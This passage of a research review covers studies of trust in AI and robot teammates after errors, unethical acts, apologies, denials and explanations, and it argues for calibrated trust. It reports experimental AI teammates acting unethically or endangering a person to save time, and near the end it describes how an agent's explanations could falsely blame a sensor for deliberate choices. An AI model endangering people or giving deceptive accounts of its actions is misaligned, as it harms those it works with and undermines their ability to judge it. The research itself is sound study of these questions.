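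*The Role of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Teammates in Enhancing Team Performance*, a review of 37 papers, is more optimistic, concluding that ethical AI teammates improve team dynamics by reducing uncertainty, ensuring fairness and making decisions more transparent. These benefits are plausible, but better dynamics don't necessarily mean higher scores. The benefits may matter more over months of work, when distrustful people can ask for another agent or leave the team. The case for an ethical teammate doesn't depend on performance, since the people in the street deserve protection even if it delays the crew by two minutes.

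### Did trust recover by the third mission?

In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, Schelble, Lancaster and colleagues (2023) found that trust in the AI had returned to its first-mission level by the third mission, which seems to contradict the forty-team result.

The two papers may describe some of the same sessions. They share three authors, and both studied teams of two people and one AI, with three missions and an ethical or unethical act in each. The abstract of the 2023 conference paper doesn't mention apologies or denials. The abstracts don't show whether the data overlap, so it would be unwise to count the papers as independent confirmations that unethical conduct lowers trust.

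The two papers' results can both be true, even if they come from the same data, because they are based on different comparisons. In the invented ratings below, trust in the unethical teammate falls and then returns to its first-mission level.

| Invented trust ratings, 1–7 | Mission 1 | Mission 2 | Mission 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical teammate | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Unethical teammate | 4.0 | 3.5 | 4.0 |

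At the end, trust in the unethical teammate was 1.5 points lower than trust in the other teammate, the same gap as after the first unethical act. The gap remained even though comparing the third mission with the first suggests that trust in the unethical teammate recovered.

The measures also differed. One of the conference paper's measures was fear, and people may become less afraid of a teammate's behaviour as they get used to it, without deciding that it is acceptable. If that happened here, it is a concern, because the teammate had just acted unethically for the third time and had given people no reason to be less afraid.

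The AI's unethical conduct damaged trust in the AI but had little effect on trust in the human teammate, although it did affect how fearful and sceptical people felt about that person. Trust in either teammate was not significantly related to how well individuals performed. The researchers note that both results differ from earlier studies in which the AI had failed through incompetence. This makes sense, because people who doubt an AI's competence have to spend time checking its work, but they may still be able to use its results if they only dislike its ethics.

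### Explaining an error or a choice

*Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct comparison of errors with ethically doubtful choices. In the study, 44 students, most of them Dutch, carried out two virtual military missions as scouts, following a partner that could detect explosives. Half the students followed a human soldier, and the rest followed a four-legged robot that an experimenter secretly controlled from another room.

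In each mission, a harmless but startling explosion went off a few metres ahead of the student. In one mission, the partner later admitted that it had given bad advice because its sensor was too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route, despite the danger, because they were losing time. Students rated the partner before the explosion, just after it, and after the explanation.

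| Average rating, 1–5 | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability: weak sensor | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Ability: chose speed | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Benevolence: weak sensor | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Benevolence: chose speed | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Integrity: weak sensor | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Integrity: chose speed | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

The explosion lowered students' ratings of the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity, and ability fell the most. After students heard about the weak sensor, the benevolence and integrity ratings returned to about their starting levels, and the ability rating partly recovered. After hearing that the partner had chosen speed over their safety, students rated its ability somewhat higher, but the integrity rating didn't recover and the benevolence rating fell further.

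Some of the recovery might have happened without any explanation, since students had walked on safely for a while before the last rating. But that was true of both missions, so it can't account for the final gap of 1.1 points in benevolence. The wording of the explanations might account for part of the gap. Only the partner with the weak sensor admitted it had failed, and Kox and colleagues think this may have made its explanation work like an apology.

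The pattern was the same for human and robot partners. With 22 students in each group, the study could have missed a modest difference, and both partners were characters on a screen. Still, the students seem to have judged the robot by its apparent intentions, much as they judged the soldier.

Explaining a deliberate choice doesn't always make things worse. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot declined to help a person because it had a more urgent task for the team. Trust fell, but it recovered faster and more fully among people who heard the reason than among people who heard nothing. In both experiments the AI put the team's goals ahead of one person's request or safety. The explanations probably had different effects because most people accept having to wait for help, but not having somebody risk their life to save time without asking them. So whether an explanation helps or does harm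 depends on whether the listener can accept the priority it reveals.

### Apologies and warnings

Apologies have worked better after honest mistakes. In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) showed people videos of someone searching two abandoned buildings with the help of a small drone. On each floor, the drone reported whether it had detected danger ahead, and halfway through each search its advice was wrong. Half the participants then heard the drone express regret and explain the error, while the others heard nothing about the error.

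An apology from the drone significantly improved trust recovery among 64 civilians but made no significant difference among 65 military participants. The researchers suggest that organisational culture may explain the difference. That is possible, but each group that heard an apology had only 32 to 35 people, so the study could easily have missed a real effect among military participants.

In one of the two buildings, the drone also stated how certain it was, and both civilians and soldiers trusted it more when it did. Among civilians, trust also fell less after the wrong advice if the drone had expressed some uncertainty beforehand. This is sensible, because a stated certainty of 70%, unlike a plain statement that a floor is safe, tells people to expect about three errors in ten. One error is then weak evidence that the drone's estimates are wrong.

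Kox, Hennekens and colleagues report that some earlier studies found that denials repaired trust better after violations of integrity, and apologies after failures of ability. Other studies found the opposite. Either result is plausible. An apology for dishonesty confirms that the teammate was dishonest, while a denial leaves room for doubt. But a denial that people don't believe looks like a second act of dishonesty.

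In the doctoral dissertation *Alexa, how can I trust you again?*, Harris (2023) tested how people explain an AI's failures. Online participants read short stories in which an AI teammate failed in competence or integrity, then either apologised or denied wrongdoing. They thought the cause of the failure was more likely to last if the AI denied wrongdoing than if it apologised. They also saw integrity failures as more lasting than competence failures.

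This could explain why ethical violations are harder to repair. If the medic thinks the agent missed the family because of fog, she can expect it to do better when the fog clears, but if she thinks it skipped the house because it values speed more than people, she will expect it to skip others. However, the results did not support most of Harris's predictions about how these beliefs relate to sympathy and to expecting the AI to change. Harris also ran a version with live teams, but too few people took part for a firm conclusion.

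The experiments on repair differed in several ways besides the type of violation.

| Experiment | What went wrong | Response | Effect on trust or perceived trustworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schelble and colleagues, forty teams | An unethical act in each of three missions | Apology or denial | Neither effectively restored trust |
| Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt | One piece of wrong advice per search | Apology with an explanation | Helped civilians; no significant effect for soldiers |
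| Kox, Hennekens and colleagues | One explosion per mission | Blamed a weak sensor | All three ratings rose |
| Kox, Hennekens and colleagues | One explosion per mission | Explained the choice of a faster route | Ability rose, benevolence fell |
| *When Robots Say No* | The robot declined to help | Explained its priorities | Faster and fuller recovery |

Trust seems easier to repair after an error than after an ethical violation. The best evidence is the comparison of two explanations for the same explosion, because little else differed between the two missions. Comparing the forty teams with the drone videos is less useful, because one teammate misbehaved in every mission and the other made an isolated mistake.

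### When repair makes trust less accurate

Researchers usually count an apology or explanation as successful if it raises trust again. But Kox (2025) stresses in *Maintaining Human-AI Trust* that people should aim for calibrated trust rather than as much trust as possible. The dissertation gives the example of an Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian while its backup operator was watching a television show.

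Suppose the search agent finds 80% of the people in the houses, but the medic believes it finds 95%. After a bad miss, she lowers her estimate to 60%. If an apology restored her estimate to 95%, she would go from underestimating the agent by 20 points to overestimating it by 15. The overestimate may be more dangerous, because she would stop checking houses she ought to check. Her estimate should be 80%, and she would need test results to know that.

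Restoring trust to its old level is appropriate only if that level was warranted. It seems to have been warranted when a robot refuses to help because it is doing something more important for the team. The person has mistaken a good teammate for an uncooperative one, and explaining the refusal corrects the mistake. When a teammate has committed a real ethical violation, the old level was probably too high, because the person didn't know what the teammate was willing to do.

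From this point of view, it was good that the apologies failed in the forty-team experiment. The unethical teammate acted unethically again in the next mission, so anyone who had believed its apology would have been wrong. A successful denial would have been worse, since it would have convinced people that a real violation had never happened.

The students also had good reason to rate the partner as less benevolent after it admitted to choosing speed, since they had learned that it would endanger them to save time. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues accept that losing trust can be a useful response to such information. A repair technique that kept the ratings from falling would have hidden something the students needed to know.

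The ability ratings are more worrying. A partner whose sensor is too weak to detect an explosive will probably miss the next one like it. Yet students rated its ability higher after learning this, and about as high as that of the partner who had knowingly taken a risky route. Some students seem to have separated the partner from its equipment. One noted that the human partner had trusted his device and based his decisions on it. This is a fair way to judge a soldier who was issued a bad detector, but it makes much less sense for a robot, because the sensor is part of the robot and anyone who follows the robot also relies on its sensor.

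A human apology is informative partly because the person who admits fault may lose face, a bonus or a job. A developer loses almost nothing by programming an apology or publishing a page of principles. A programmed apology should therefore change the medic's mind only if it comes with something a bad agent would struggle to provide, such as a tested correction to the route planner.

The same applies to explanations. The partner behaved the same way in both missions, so the students' ratings diverged because of what it told them. A developer trying to protect an agent's reputation could learn from this to blame a sensor for everything, including the agent's deliberate choices. The medic could catch this only by comparing the explanation with a record of what the camera detected and when the agent chose its route.
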